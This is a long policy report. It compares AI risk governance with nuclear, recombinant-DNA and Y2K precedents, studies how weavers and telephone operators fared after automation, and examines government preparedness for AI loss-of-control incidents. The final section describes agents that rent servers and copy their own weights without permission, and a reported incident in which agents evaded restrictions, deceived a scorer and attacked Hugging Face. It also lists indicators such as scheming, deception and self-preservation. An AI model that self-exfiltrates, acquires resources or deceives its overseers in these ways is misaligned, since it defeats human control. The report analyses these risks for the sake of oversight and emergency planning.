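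Secrecy is unlikely to preserve that lead. Toby Ord studied how information leaked from the Manhattan Project, America's wartime programme to build the bomb, and concluded that key ideas about AI would leak too, even under the same security. Hatz reports that Ord rejects plans that leave safety work until just before someone builds very powerful AI, because rivals would be too close behind to allow much time for it.

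Violations of an AI treaty would be at least as hard to detect as underground nuclear tests, because data centres look much alike from outside. Many proposals therefore focus on advanced computer chips, much as nuclear controls focus on uranium, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Baker argues in a 2023 study of nuclear verification that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as with a nuclear one if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance.

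The comparison between chips and uranium has two weaknesses. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect, and once a developer has released a finished model, controls on the chips that trained it do much less good. In 1946 experts thought uranium was rare enough for an international body to control every useful mine, but by the 1950s prospectors had found far more of it. Chips could also stop being a useful point of control if better software let developers train dangerous models with far fewer of them.

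AI has no fixed deadline like 1 January 2000. Experts' forecasts for advanced AI range from a few years to a few decades, so a government can always find a credible reason to wait. Replacing old encryption is much more like fixing Y2K, since it also starts with an inventory. Many organisations that prepared for Y2K discovered that their lists of computer systems were wrong or didn't exist. Unlike with Y2K, nobody knows when the threat will arrive, in this case when attackers will be able to break the old encryption, so the official deadlines are only guesses at a safe date.

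Y2K also shows that commercial pressure can make businesses careful when they would suffer from their own mistakes. A bank that ignored the fault would have damaged its own accounts, whereas an AI company that lost control of a model might mostly harm other people, and until then it could win customers by moving faster than its rivals. Making developers pay for the damage their systems cause would give them some of the same incentive to be careful, but no company could pay for a catastrophe.

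For anyone who, like Christiano, fears a takeover within three years, the most worrying comparison is how long it takes to make rules. Rules for AI that came as quickly as the NIH guidelines might arrive in time, but an international agreement that took as long as the test ban would come far too late. A shocking accident could speed up an agreement, though rivals may still not want one. The governments signed the test ban within ten months of the missile crisis, yet ten months after Hiroshima the negotiations were making no progress.

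### Scholars who reject the nuclear comparison

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA among the clearest precedents for governing advanced AI. Others, including *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), object to the comparison because nuclear energy depends on a well-defined set of techniques and on particular materials that are unevenly spread around the world.

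Critics in Hatz's review, such as Klyman and Piliero, add that a nuclear weapon has one narrow purpose while AI has uses throughout the economy. Unlike a ban on bombs, a broad ban on AI might deprive people of spreadsheets or medical scans. Private companies also lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. No event has yet convinced the world that AI is dangerous, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

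Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison useful. It gives people words for discussing rivalry and deterrence, shows what is likely to fail, and reminds them that governments once seriously discussed ideas as radical as international ownership of uranium. The IAEA is her main example of how a poor match can still be useful, because asking why its methods wouldn't work for software helps show what an AI agency would need. Current proposals for such an agency range from a body that only sets standards to one with inspectors.

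This defence is mostly convincing, but it makes the analogy rather hard to refute. If both similarities and differences provide lessons, almost any comparison will seem useful. A lesson should carry over only if the cause of the old result is also present in the new case. Baruch's plan failed partly because each side had to take a risk before it could check on the other, and AI treaties would face that problem too. The biologists' halt worked partly because they had a common funder, which AI companies lack.

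Even a careful comparison rests on very few examples. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the Baruch Plan in depth but acknowledge the weakness of reasoning from a single case. Adding recombinant DNA and Y2K helps only a little. All three warnings became famous because influential people took them seriously, so they can't show how often governments ignore experts' warnings or how often such warnings are mistaken.

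## How workers fared when machines took over their trades

A sudden AI transition could put people out of work as well as expose them to attacks or accidents. Machines have displaced whole trades before, and two well-documented cases are the hand-loom weavers of Britain and the telephone operators of the United States. In both cases, people already in the trade fared much worse than those young enough to choose another one.

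### The weavers' rise and fall

In the 1770s a British cotton weaver worked at a hand loom in his own cottage and earned about 70% of a building labourer's wage. In the 1780s new spinning factories made so much cheap yarn that manufacturers needed far more weavers to turn it into cloth. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that between 1793 and 1817 the shortage of weavers raised their earnings to about a third more than a building labourer's. By the early nineteenth century, one in ten British men wove cotton.

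Hand-loom weavers' high wages made them worth replacing. The first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1802, wove about half as fast as a good hand weaver. It could still compete because factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and paid the women who operated it less than a hand-loom weaver earned. A new machine for preparing the yarn also let each woman run two looms. Allen calculates that if weavers had still earned 70% of a labourer's wage, a power loom would have needed to be about twice as fast to compete. Looms didn't reach that speed until around 1820, so the weavers' high wages may have made the power loom viable nearly two decades earlier.

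| Year | Share of cotton cloth woven by power | Power looms | Hand-loom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 0% | None in use | 37,000 |
| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,000 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1835 | 71% | 109,000 | 188,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

Many of these figures are estimates. For the early years, Allen divided the amount of yarn by what one weaver could use in a year.

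Hand-loom weavers' pay fell years before most of their jobs disappeared. Between 1820 and 1832, the share of cloth woven on power looms rose from a tenth to more than half, but the number of hand-loom weavers fell by only 5%. They could keep working if they accepted lower pay as cloth got cheaper, and in the 1820s their pay fell to bare subsistence. Employment figures alone would not have shown these first ten years of damage. More than two-thirds of the jobs disappeared between 1835 and 1845. By the middle of the century, a building labourer earned three to four times as much as a hand weaver.

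Low wages can also keep employers from adopting a machine. In the 1840s, people in Ulster still wove linen by hand because Irish labour was too cheap to replace. Power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, and they had already driven most British cotton weavers out of business. After the famine, deaths and emigration pushed wages up, and manufacturers began to install power looms in the 1850s.

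### Soldiers, hangings and two inquiries

In 1811 stocking-makers in Nottinghamshire began smashing their employers' knitting frames. They called themselves Luddites, after an imaginary leader, and over the next five years machine-breaking spread to cloth finishers in Yorkshire and weavers in Lancashire. Power looms can't have caused much of this, because they wove only 1% of cotton cloth in 1812. War had disrupted trade, food was expensive, and many stocking-makers were angrier about low pay and shoddy goods than about machinery itself.

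Parliament responded by making frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and the authorities in York hanged 17 men in January 1813. In 1826, Lancashire weavers who really were losing work to power looms destroyed about 1,000 of the machines in a few days, but six years later there were 100,000 power looms.

The weavers also petitioned Parliament. A House of Commons committee heard their evidence in 1834 and 1835 and was sympathetic to local boards that would set minimum rates of pay, but the House rejected the idea. A royal commission that studied the trade from 1837 to 1841 opposed fixing wages and mainly advised weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it. By then they were already leaving in large numbers. Many weavers had relied on poor relief to top up their earnings, but Parliament had meanwhile made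 it harder to get relief outside a workhouse.

A legal minimum rate might not have saved the hand weavers. According to Allen, the power loom had become profitable because hand weaving was expensive, so a higher rate would have helped the weavers who kept their work but made others lose theirs sooner. Paying weavers to retrain or retire would have avoided this problem, but Parliament didn't try it.

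### Half a century of slow wages

The weavers' collapse came when British workers in general were gaining little from industrialisation. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) names this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Wages here are "real", meaning adjusted for the cost of living.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
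| 1780 to 1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840 to 1900 | 90% | 123% |

Average real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830. Someone who started work at 15 in 1790 would have been 65 by the time wages began to catch up. Earnings also differed widely between trades. Building labourers' real earnings rose steadily throughout, while the weavers' soared and then collapsed.

In Allen's explanation, the new technology needed a great deal of capital, so the owners of capital could earn more from it. The profit rate roughly doubled, from near 10% to over 20%, and profits grew from about a fifth of national income to more than two-fifths. Owners reinvested much of their profits. Around mid-century, investment caught up with what the technology required, and wages then rose along with productivity.

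Other economic historians dispute the figures. Gregory Clark thinks wages grew faster, and the economy more slowly, than in the series Allen uses, which would make workers the winners of the industrial revolution. Allen replies that Clark's series do not convincingly improve on the older ones.

Nicholas Crafts accepts that output per worker grew faster than what workers could buy, but he finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the goods workers make get cheaper relative to the goods they buy. Suppose a worker makes 10 pieces of cloth that sell for £1 each and earns £5, half their value. Later he makes 15 pieces that sell for 67p each and still earns £5, so his share is still half. If he spends £4 on food and rent, which cost the same as before, and £1 on cloth, he is only about 7% better off despite producing 50% more.

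Allen's own figures are consistent with this. When he uses the prices of the time, labour's share of income falls only from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. He also acknowledges that wars, bad harvests and tariffs on imported grain kept food expensive, though he suspects these were incidental.

Either way, ordinary workers waited decades for much of the benefit, but the best remedy depends on which explanation is right. If profits were absorbing the gains, a government could have taxed those profits and shared out the money, but if expensive food was the problem, cutting the grain tariffs sooner would have done more good.

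### The night the operators' work ended

In 1920 operators connected most American telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Nearly all operators were women, and most were young. They made up about 2% of the country's female workforce, and AT&T, the dominant telephone company, was its largest employer. Rotary dials and automatic switches let callers connect local calls themselves. Preparing an exchange for the new system took two or three years, but the changeover itself took a few minutes.

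*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched to dialling at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939. If young women's employment fell in Lawrence after 1924 but not in Lowell, the switch would be a likely cause. Feigenbaum and Gross made this kind of comparison across 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched by 1940. They found many of the switch dates in old newspapers.

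A city's population explained AT&T's choice of cities far better than anything else did, because manual switchboards became unmanageable as networks grew. Employment had also been changing in much the same way in both groups of cities before the switch. Both findings make it less likely that AT&T skewed the comparison by choosing cities where women could easily find other work.

To find out what happened to individual operators, Feigenbaum and Gross traced more than 27,000 of them from one census to the next, ten years later. This is normally very hard because most women changed their surname when they married, so the researchers used family trees that genealogists had put online. They then compared the operators with neighbours of a similar age and background who had other jobs.

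Operators whose city switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later than those whose city did not, a drop of about a third. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Operators who stayed in work were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and the typical pay in their occupations was about 5% lower than it would otherwise have been. The pay figures are for whole occupations, so they may miss women who earned less in the same kind of job.

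A 1933 report by the US Women's Bureau, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, describes what happened to 78 displaced telephone operators. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found jobs elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and restaurants. Many had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

### The young women who came after them

The number of young telephone operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city switched to automatic dialing. Turnover was so high that more than one in eight white, American-born women born around 1900 had probably worked as an operator at some point, so the next generation lost a common first job. Yet that generation's employment rate did not fall. In the main estimate, it rose by 0.03 percentage points, effectively zero.

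That result is less certain than it sounds. The lost jobs amounted to only 0.66% of all young women in the group, and the margin of error on the employment rate is about 0.8 points either way. So the data can't quite rule out a fall in employment equal to all the lost operator jobs, although several other tests also found no fall.

Among young women with jobs, the share who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in typing and secretarial work by 0.5. The youngest more often went into restaurants, which paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no general fall in wages, but their wage data are too rough to rule out a change of 10%.

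They think employers found new uses for women whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. For example, a doctor who had wanted a stenographer to take notes no longer had to compete with AT&T to hire one.

Young white women were in a relatively good position to benefit. AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940, and many other employers discriminated too, so a group with fewer choices might have had more trouble. Jobs also mattered: in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, where work was scarce, women's employment did fall after the switch.

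### Why some workers recovered and others didn't

Some of the best evidence on how long recovery from job losses takes comes from trade, since imports can destroy jobs much as machines do. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson have studied what competition from China did to American manufacturing towns. The surge in imports levelled off around 2010, yet in 2019 the hardest-hit areas still had a smaller share of adults in work than they would otherwise have had. Government benefits replaced only a small part of the lost income. In a 2025 paper, the three economists and two colleagues found that the number of jobs in these areas had recovered, but mainly because people who had been too young to work when the imports arrived took jobs in services.

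How much workers suffered depended on how quickly their jobs disappeared compared with how long people usually stayed in them. A telephone operator could lose her work overnight, but up to 40% of operators left every year anyway, so a telephone company could shed many jobs just by hiring fewer people. The power loom took about 25 years to replace most hand weaving, but weaving was a lifelong trade for many men, and 25 years is much shorter than a working life. Older operators were more likely than younger ones to have made a career of the job, which explains why they did worse.

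The operators also benefited from being spread out. They held about 2% of women's jobs in thousands of towns, and AT&T took almost 60 years to convert those towns to the machines. A separate study by Feigenbaum and Gross found that it took so long because the operators' work was tied to nearly everything else the company did, so AT&T had to reorganise around the machines first. Cotton weavers, by contrast, were concentrated in and around Lancashire, so when weaving stopped paying, their neighbours were losing income too and had less to spend in local shops. Manufacturing towns had the same problem when Chinese imports arrived.

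Other work helped only if displaced workers could get it. When telephone operators lost their jobs, offices were growing and wanted to hire young women with a high-school education. Building labourers' wages were rising while handloom weavers starved, but a 50-year-old weaver probably couldn't carry bricks all day, and the new weaving factories preferred to hire women at lower wages.

The evidence is weakest on public support, because neither group got much of it. The telephone companies asked local businesses to hire displaced operators, which may have helped some of the women. The British state mostly left the weavers without help, so their history shows how badly workers can fare without support but not how much difference it would have made.

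### If many occupations were hit at once

A sudden transition would most change the availability of other work. Suppose 1,000 people in a town look for work each year and local employers have 1,000 vacancies. If 200 operators lose their jobs, 1,200 people compete for those vacancies, which is manageable. If ten occupations of that size disappear in the same year and employers halve their hiring because they are automating too, 3,000 people compete for 500 jobs. The closest cases to this in the telephone study are the Depression cities, where the reassuring result did not hold.

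Spreading the losses across the country helped the operators because each town lost only a few jobs and most of its other employers were still hiring. It would protect people less if AI replaced office work everywhere within a few years, and moving to another city would not help much. Public support would also become harder to pay for, since more people would need it while fewer paid tax on their wages.

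The speed at which machines replace workers might change less. AT&T took decades to replace its operators, partly because automatic switching was at first profitable only in larger markets. This gives some support to the view that AI will spread slowly. But many employers replacing workers at the same time could eliminate jobs faster than workers retire, even if each employer moved slowly.

The next generation's prospects are the hardest to judge. Young Americans are already losing ground in the jobs most exposed to AI, much as young women once lost switchboard jobs, and they too may find other work. But women could become secretaries instead because the machines that replaced operators could not type. If AI can learn a new job as quickly as a person can, employers may also give it the new jobs they create.

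## What governments have ready if control is slipping

Governments can respond to job losses over several years, but they might have only hours to respond if AI agents were escaping their developer's control. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an early study of how the American government would handle an AI emergency, draws on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also prepare without knowing what form a threat will take or when it will come.

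*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides an emergency into four steps: detecting the problem, verifying it, responding and recovering. The response has two parts, containing the AI and then making sure it can't start again.

Suppose that late on a Friday, an engineer at a Californian AI company notices that agents doing research on the company's computers have used its account to rent servers in England and Ireland. The agents also seem to have copied their model's weights there, and nobody asked them to do either.

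### Noticing the signs

An engineer first has to recognise that control is slipping. In a 2025 report for the RAND Corporation, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring. It is harder for openly released models, which anyone can change and run unobserved.

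One attempt at a common list comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method from intelligence agencies, which decide in advance what an enemy would do before an attack and then watch for it. They propose seven indicators:

- scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate
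- manipulating people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get round human control
- deception
- self-preservation
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a wrong goal learned in training
- drifting away from the intended behaviour over time

The rented servers fit the fifth indicator, and the copied weights may fit the fourth.

The same paper grades the overall danger from 0 to 5. At level 0 nobody has seen any of these signs, and at level 1 they have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 means a consistent pattern of them. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, controls have failed and attempts to correct the AI don't work.

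This scale combines where a behaviour appeared with how serious it was, which would make it hard to use for incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face. The attack began in a test, which suggests level 1. But the agents took resources without permission, coordinated to get round their restrictions, tried to deceive a scorer and did measurable harm, which suggests level 4.

### Who has to be told

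California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Friday incident hasn't hurt anyone.

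Another category in the law might apply, covering a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that they had nothing to report.

European rules fit the incident better. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, gives them two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, explicitly including a model copying out its own weights. However, the Act exempts research and testing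 before a model goes on the market. If these agents run on an unreleased model, the company might argue that it doesn't have to report yet.

Britain has no similar law for AI developers. Its rules on cyber incidents mostly concern disrupted services, so they probably would not cover the English servers, which are running normally for a customer account that is paying its bills.

All these deadlines also start only when the company knows what has happened. OpenAI took until 20 July to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. From that date, the European code's five days would have ended on 25 July and California's 15 days on 4 August, well after Hugging Face had ended the attack.

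The engineer's manager might also tell her it is nothing. SB 53 mainly protects employees who report a catastrophic danger when their job is to assess or manage such risks. If she works on something else, she may have to rely on more general laws. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments set up disclosure channels and protections for AI companies' employees, and consider requiring incident reports.

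### Checking that the alert is real

There could be an innocent explanation, such as a colleague starting an experiment and forgetting to tell anyone. Or a thief may have taken over the agents' account, which would be a serious crime but not loss of control in the usual sense.

Even a good check would produce many false alarms if real emergencies are rare. Suppose companies investigate 1,000 alerts a year and only one is real. A check that wrongly confirms 2% of the others would produce about 20 false alarms along with the real one. A government that shut down a data centre after every confirmed alert would be wrong about 95% of the time, so early responses need to cause little disruption and be easy to reverse.

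Outside investigators would need the company's records. The US government's AI testing body, which the Associated Press says is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has mostly worked with companies through voluntary agreements. The FBI can get a search warrant only if it has grounds to suspect a crime.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely AI systems are to cause such incidents. Its definition of loss of control, which Stix and colleagues quote in full, is much wider than the safety report's. It includes an AI that behaves "contrary to its instruction or programming" or goes beyond its intended scope. The definition ends with the phrase "harmful to humanity", but this may apply only to the last item on the list, so read literally, the bill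 could cover a chatbot that answers in French when asked for English. It would certainly cover the Friday incident, but it would set up evaluations rather than an emergency response.

Britain's AI Security Institute may have the most relevant expertise, but it has to be invited to help. 10 Downing Street says Burnham is "offering" the institute's help with independent evaluations and has "asked" companies to be transparent.

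The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An independent panel of scientists can also send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model. These powers suit an investigation that lasts weeks, since the Commission has to give a company time to answer a request for information.

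### Deciding how serious it is

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, and companies' safety plans differ on when to escalate. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary crisis. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say these confirmed a gap in knowledge about what loss of control could lead to. A minister might also need basic terms such as "model weights" explained before responding to an incident.

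Stix and colleagues distinguish a "deviation" from "bounded" loss of control by the level of economic damage that American agencies use to define a national-level event. This works well for classifying past incidents, but it is less helpful on Friday night, when the agents have cost the company only the price of some servers.

Gruetzemacher grades incidents by the response they would need. If control would be impossible to regain, there is no point in planning a response, and all the effort has to go into prevention. If it would be extremely costly but possible, he asks whether the incident is "adversarial", meaning that the AI deliberately works against human control, or "accidental". Accidents include AI systems that interact too fast for people to supervise, and societies that depend on AI too much to switch it off. He then proposes three classes of response:

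| Class | Adversarial | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI against the one at fault | Automatic off switches, sealed-off environments, points where a person must approve the next step |
| 1 | Splitting or shutting down networks, cutting off computing power, acting with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency limits on computing |
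| 2 | Shutting down power and production, with catastrophic damage accepted to prevent human extinction or something close to it | Shutdowns in several countries at once, separating their infrastructure |

Responses to accidents are automatic, prepared in advance and easy to reset, like a stock exchange's circuit breakers. In adversarial incidents, people need to choose each step because the AI may adapt to the previous one.

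But the two can look alike at first. The agents in July kept finding ways round their restrictions, which looked adversarial, but METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how a test was scored. A circuit breaker that resets after an hour could be a mistake if the AI is willing to wait. It would probably be safer to begin with the mildest measures meant for an adversarial AI and keep automatic resets off until someone understands the cause.

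### Who could order a shutdown?

In June 2026 Anthropic had to take two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a US government directive about a possible security issue, although it thought the action unwarranted, according to Newsday (2026). This precedent would be more useful if the danger came from customers using a model than if it came from a copy that the company no longer controlled.

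American law offers several powers that Congress wrote for other emergencies:

- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can order federal civilian agencies to disconnect systems, but it can't give the same order to a private company.
- With a court's permission, the FBI can seize servers or remove malicious code from other people's computers, as it did on hundreds of email servers in 2021.
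- The energy secretary can give emergency orders to electricity companies once the president has declared a grid security emergency.
- Under the Communications Act of 1934, the president can close communications facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one.

None of these gives an official clear authority to order an AI company to stop running a model on its own computers. A president could give the order anyway and leave the courts to decide later whether it was legal.

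Britain has a broader emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including through disruption to communications, energy or money. They could probably use it to close a data centre in England. They would have to show that the need was urgent and that existing laws might not be enough. Parliament would have to approve the regulations within seven days, and the regulations would lapse after 30 days. Ministers didn't use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic. On Friday night they would have to argue that files on a rented computer were about to cause serious damage.

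The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer for refusing. That would stop the company from selling the model in Europe, but it wouldn't switch off a copy running in Ireland. The Irish government would have to decide whether to do that, because powers over policing and national security belong to the member states.

### Containing the copies

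The fastest response probably wouldn't need a minister. The AI company could close the agents' accounts and stop the runs on its own computers, and the cloud companies could suspend the rented servers. A list, drawn up in advance, of people who can take those steps at any hour may therefore be more useful than a new cabinet committee.

How quickly governments need to respond depends on how fast the copies spread. If the number of servers running them doubled every six hours, one server would become four after 12 hours and 256 after two days, which is the shortest reporting deadline in the European code. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant resources before anyone notices. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls may not be enough.

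Gruetzemacher's plan would contain an AI by cutting off what it needs to operate, which could include data centres, networks, electricity, robots and factories. He also mentions a RAND analysis of more desperate options, including an internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can destroy electronics over a huge area. Few governments would consider either unless they were nearly certain that the alternative was worse.

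Containing the AI doesn't get rid of it. An AI working against people might leave dormant copies on other devices or persuade somebody to restart it. If officials reconnected the networks before dealing with those copies, they would have to contain it again. OpenAI had a mild form of this problem in July, when it found another version of the attacking models running after it thought it had shut them down.

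### Bringing services back

Governments are best prepared for recovery, because much of it doesn't depend on what caused the emergency. A hospital that loses power needs a generator whether the cause is a storm or an AI emergency. British law requires councils, police forces and health services to plan for emergencies. In the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency coordinates help after a disaster, and EU countries can request help from one another through a shared civil protection system.

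None of them has an agreed way to decide whether it is safe to reconnect. The Department for Work and Pensions faced a small version of this decision after the cyberattack in November, when it kept services closed for days because restoring them too soon might have made things worse. The department was deciding only about its own systems. After a wider shutdown, officials in several countries would have to agree that no copies of the AI remained, and a mistake in one country could endanger the others.

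Gruetzemacher argues convincingly for preparing for a shutdown as well as for the AI. Leaders who know that a shutdown would cut off food and medicine will hesitate to order one, perhaps for too long. Reserve power and secure supplies would make a shutdown less harmful and therefore easier to order in time. He also thinks an AI considering a takeover might be deterred if it knew that people could withstand a shutdown. That is much more speculative, but the supplies would be useful anyway.

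He calls such measures politically easy compared with slowing AI development. They may still be hard to fund, since many hospitals and power grids are poorly protected even against familiar threats. In September Burnham announced a partnership with the United States that would use AI to defend critical infrastructure, according to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*.

### What the new agreements require

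Several agreements since September could help to fill these gaps, but none of them is legally binding.

| Agreement | Who has accepted it | What could help in an emergency | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six American technology companies and President Trump | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None in law |
| US–China channel, September 2026 | The two governments | A way to contact each other about AI incidents | None announced |
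| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups | Ways to interrupt a model, and better incident alerts | None announced |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Companies that helped draft them, without formally signing | Human responsibility for the gravest decisions | None |
| Manchester Compact, planned for November 2027 | Nobody yet | Fast incident reports, and people able to step in | Not yet decided |

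In September the Associated Press described the White House accord as an agreement to "self-police". It might help before an emergency, if an auditor discovered that a company had nobody on call at weekends. The US–China channel would matter if some of the copies turned up on Chinese servers. Like the nuclear hotline of 1963, it lets either government send a warning but doesn't require it to.

The Paris Call comes closest to an emergency plan. President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants on 9 November, and ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes their commitments. Developers said they would disclose their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models and create ways to interrupt them. Governments said they would open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for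 large-scale damage, including across borders. All the signatories promised to strengthen early warnings of serious incidents, including possible loss of control, and to study a new mechanism for international cooperation.

Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as the governments that signed. Britain, Japan and the American treasury secretary took part in the meeting but are not on the list. The list also includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or xAI.

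The promised shutdown mechanisms could help in the Friday incident, but only if somebody had tested them and staff knew who was allowed to order their use. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. A mechanism on the company's own computers also wouldn't stop copies of the AI that had already reached other computers.

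King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The Ditchley Foundation, the charity that organised the drafting, says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). One principle holds that a decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty, must remain a real human decision, not a ceremonial one. The text also says that "red lines" on AI that copies itself, biological weapons and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement. The Friday agents would have crossed the line on self-copying, but the principles include no duty to report this, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026).

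Burnham wants the G20's leaders to agree the Manchester Compact at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. These standards could supply some of the missing detail, such as what counts as an incident and how quickly developers should report it. The statement that 22 leaders signed in September also left difficult details, including capability thresholds, to later negotiations, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

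### Are voluntary terms good enough?

At the Bletchley summit in 2023, Rishi Sunak made the classic argument for voluntary terms, saying governments should fully understand AI before rushing to regulate it. Leading companies agreed there to give governments deeper access to their models, the Star Tribune reported in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. Britain's institute has learned a lot from that kind of access, though no law requires companies to give it.

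Voluntary terms are also quick to agree and easy to change. Experts don't yet agree on the warning signs of loss of control, so a law might lock in the wrong ones for years. A promise can be a first step towards a binding rule. In November Macron called a separate charter on protecting children from AI part of "the start" of frontier AI regulation and said France would push for European rules, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026).

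Critics reply that the first step has already lasted a long time. After the Paris summit of February 2025, the columnist Parmy Olson complained that its declaration was vaguer than those of earlier summits. In *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, she argues that governments shouldn't wait for a disaster, as they did with cars, making seat belts compulsory only after thousands of people had died. She reports that the physicist Max Tegmark wanted companies to be required to test their models, as they had earlier promised to do.

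The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the King's principles but told the BBC that companies can't keep deciding alone what happens. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) also reports his complaint that companies warn of existential risks from their own products while governments offer them tax cuts and data centres.

A more practical objection is that a company is most likely to break a voluntary promise when keeping it would hurt its business. If it reports the Friday incident, it could lose customers and perhaps a product launch. Those losses would be for nothing if the agents turned out to be harmless, so the company may be tempted to wait until Monday. A legal deadline would make waiting risky too, and the company would know that its rivals also had to report their incidents.

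Some laws already combine the two approaches. SB 53 lets large developers write their own safety frameworks but requires them to publish and follow them. Its weakness is the fine, which is at most $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in annual sales takes in that much in about ten minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion.

Voluntary terms are reasonable for what experts still don't understand well, such as how to test a model for hidden goals, but they are much harder to defend for simple emergency duties. A government doesn't need to settle how likely a takeover is before requiring a company to report a self-copying model within 24 hours, keep someone on call and test its shutdown procedure once a year. These duties would cost little, and a legislature could repeal them if they proved useless. Each government would also have to name an official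 to receive the reports and say what that person may order.
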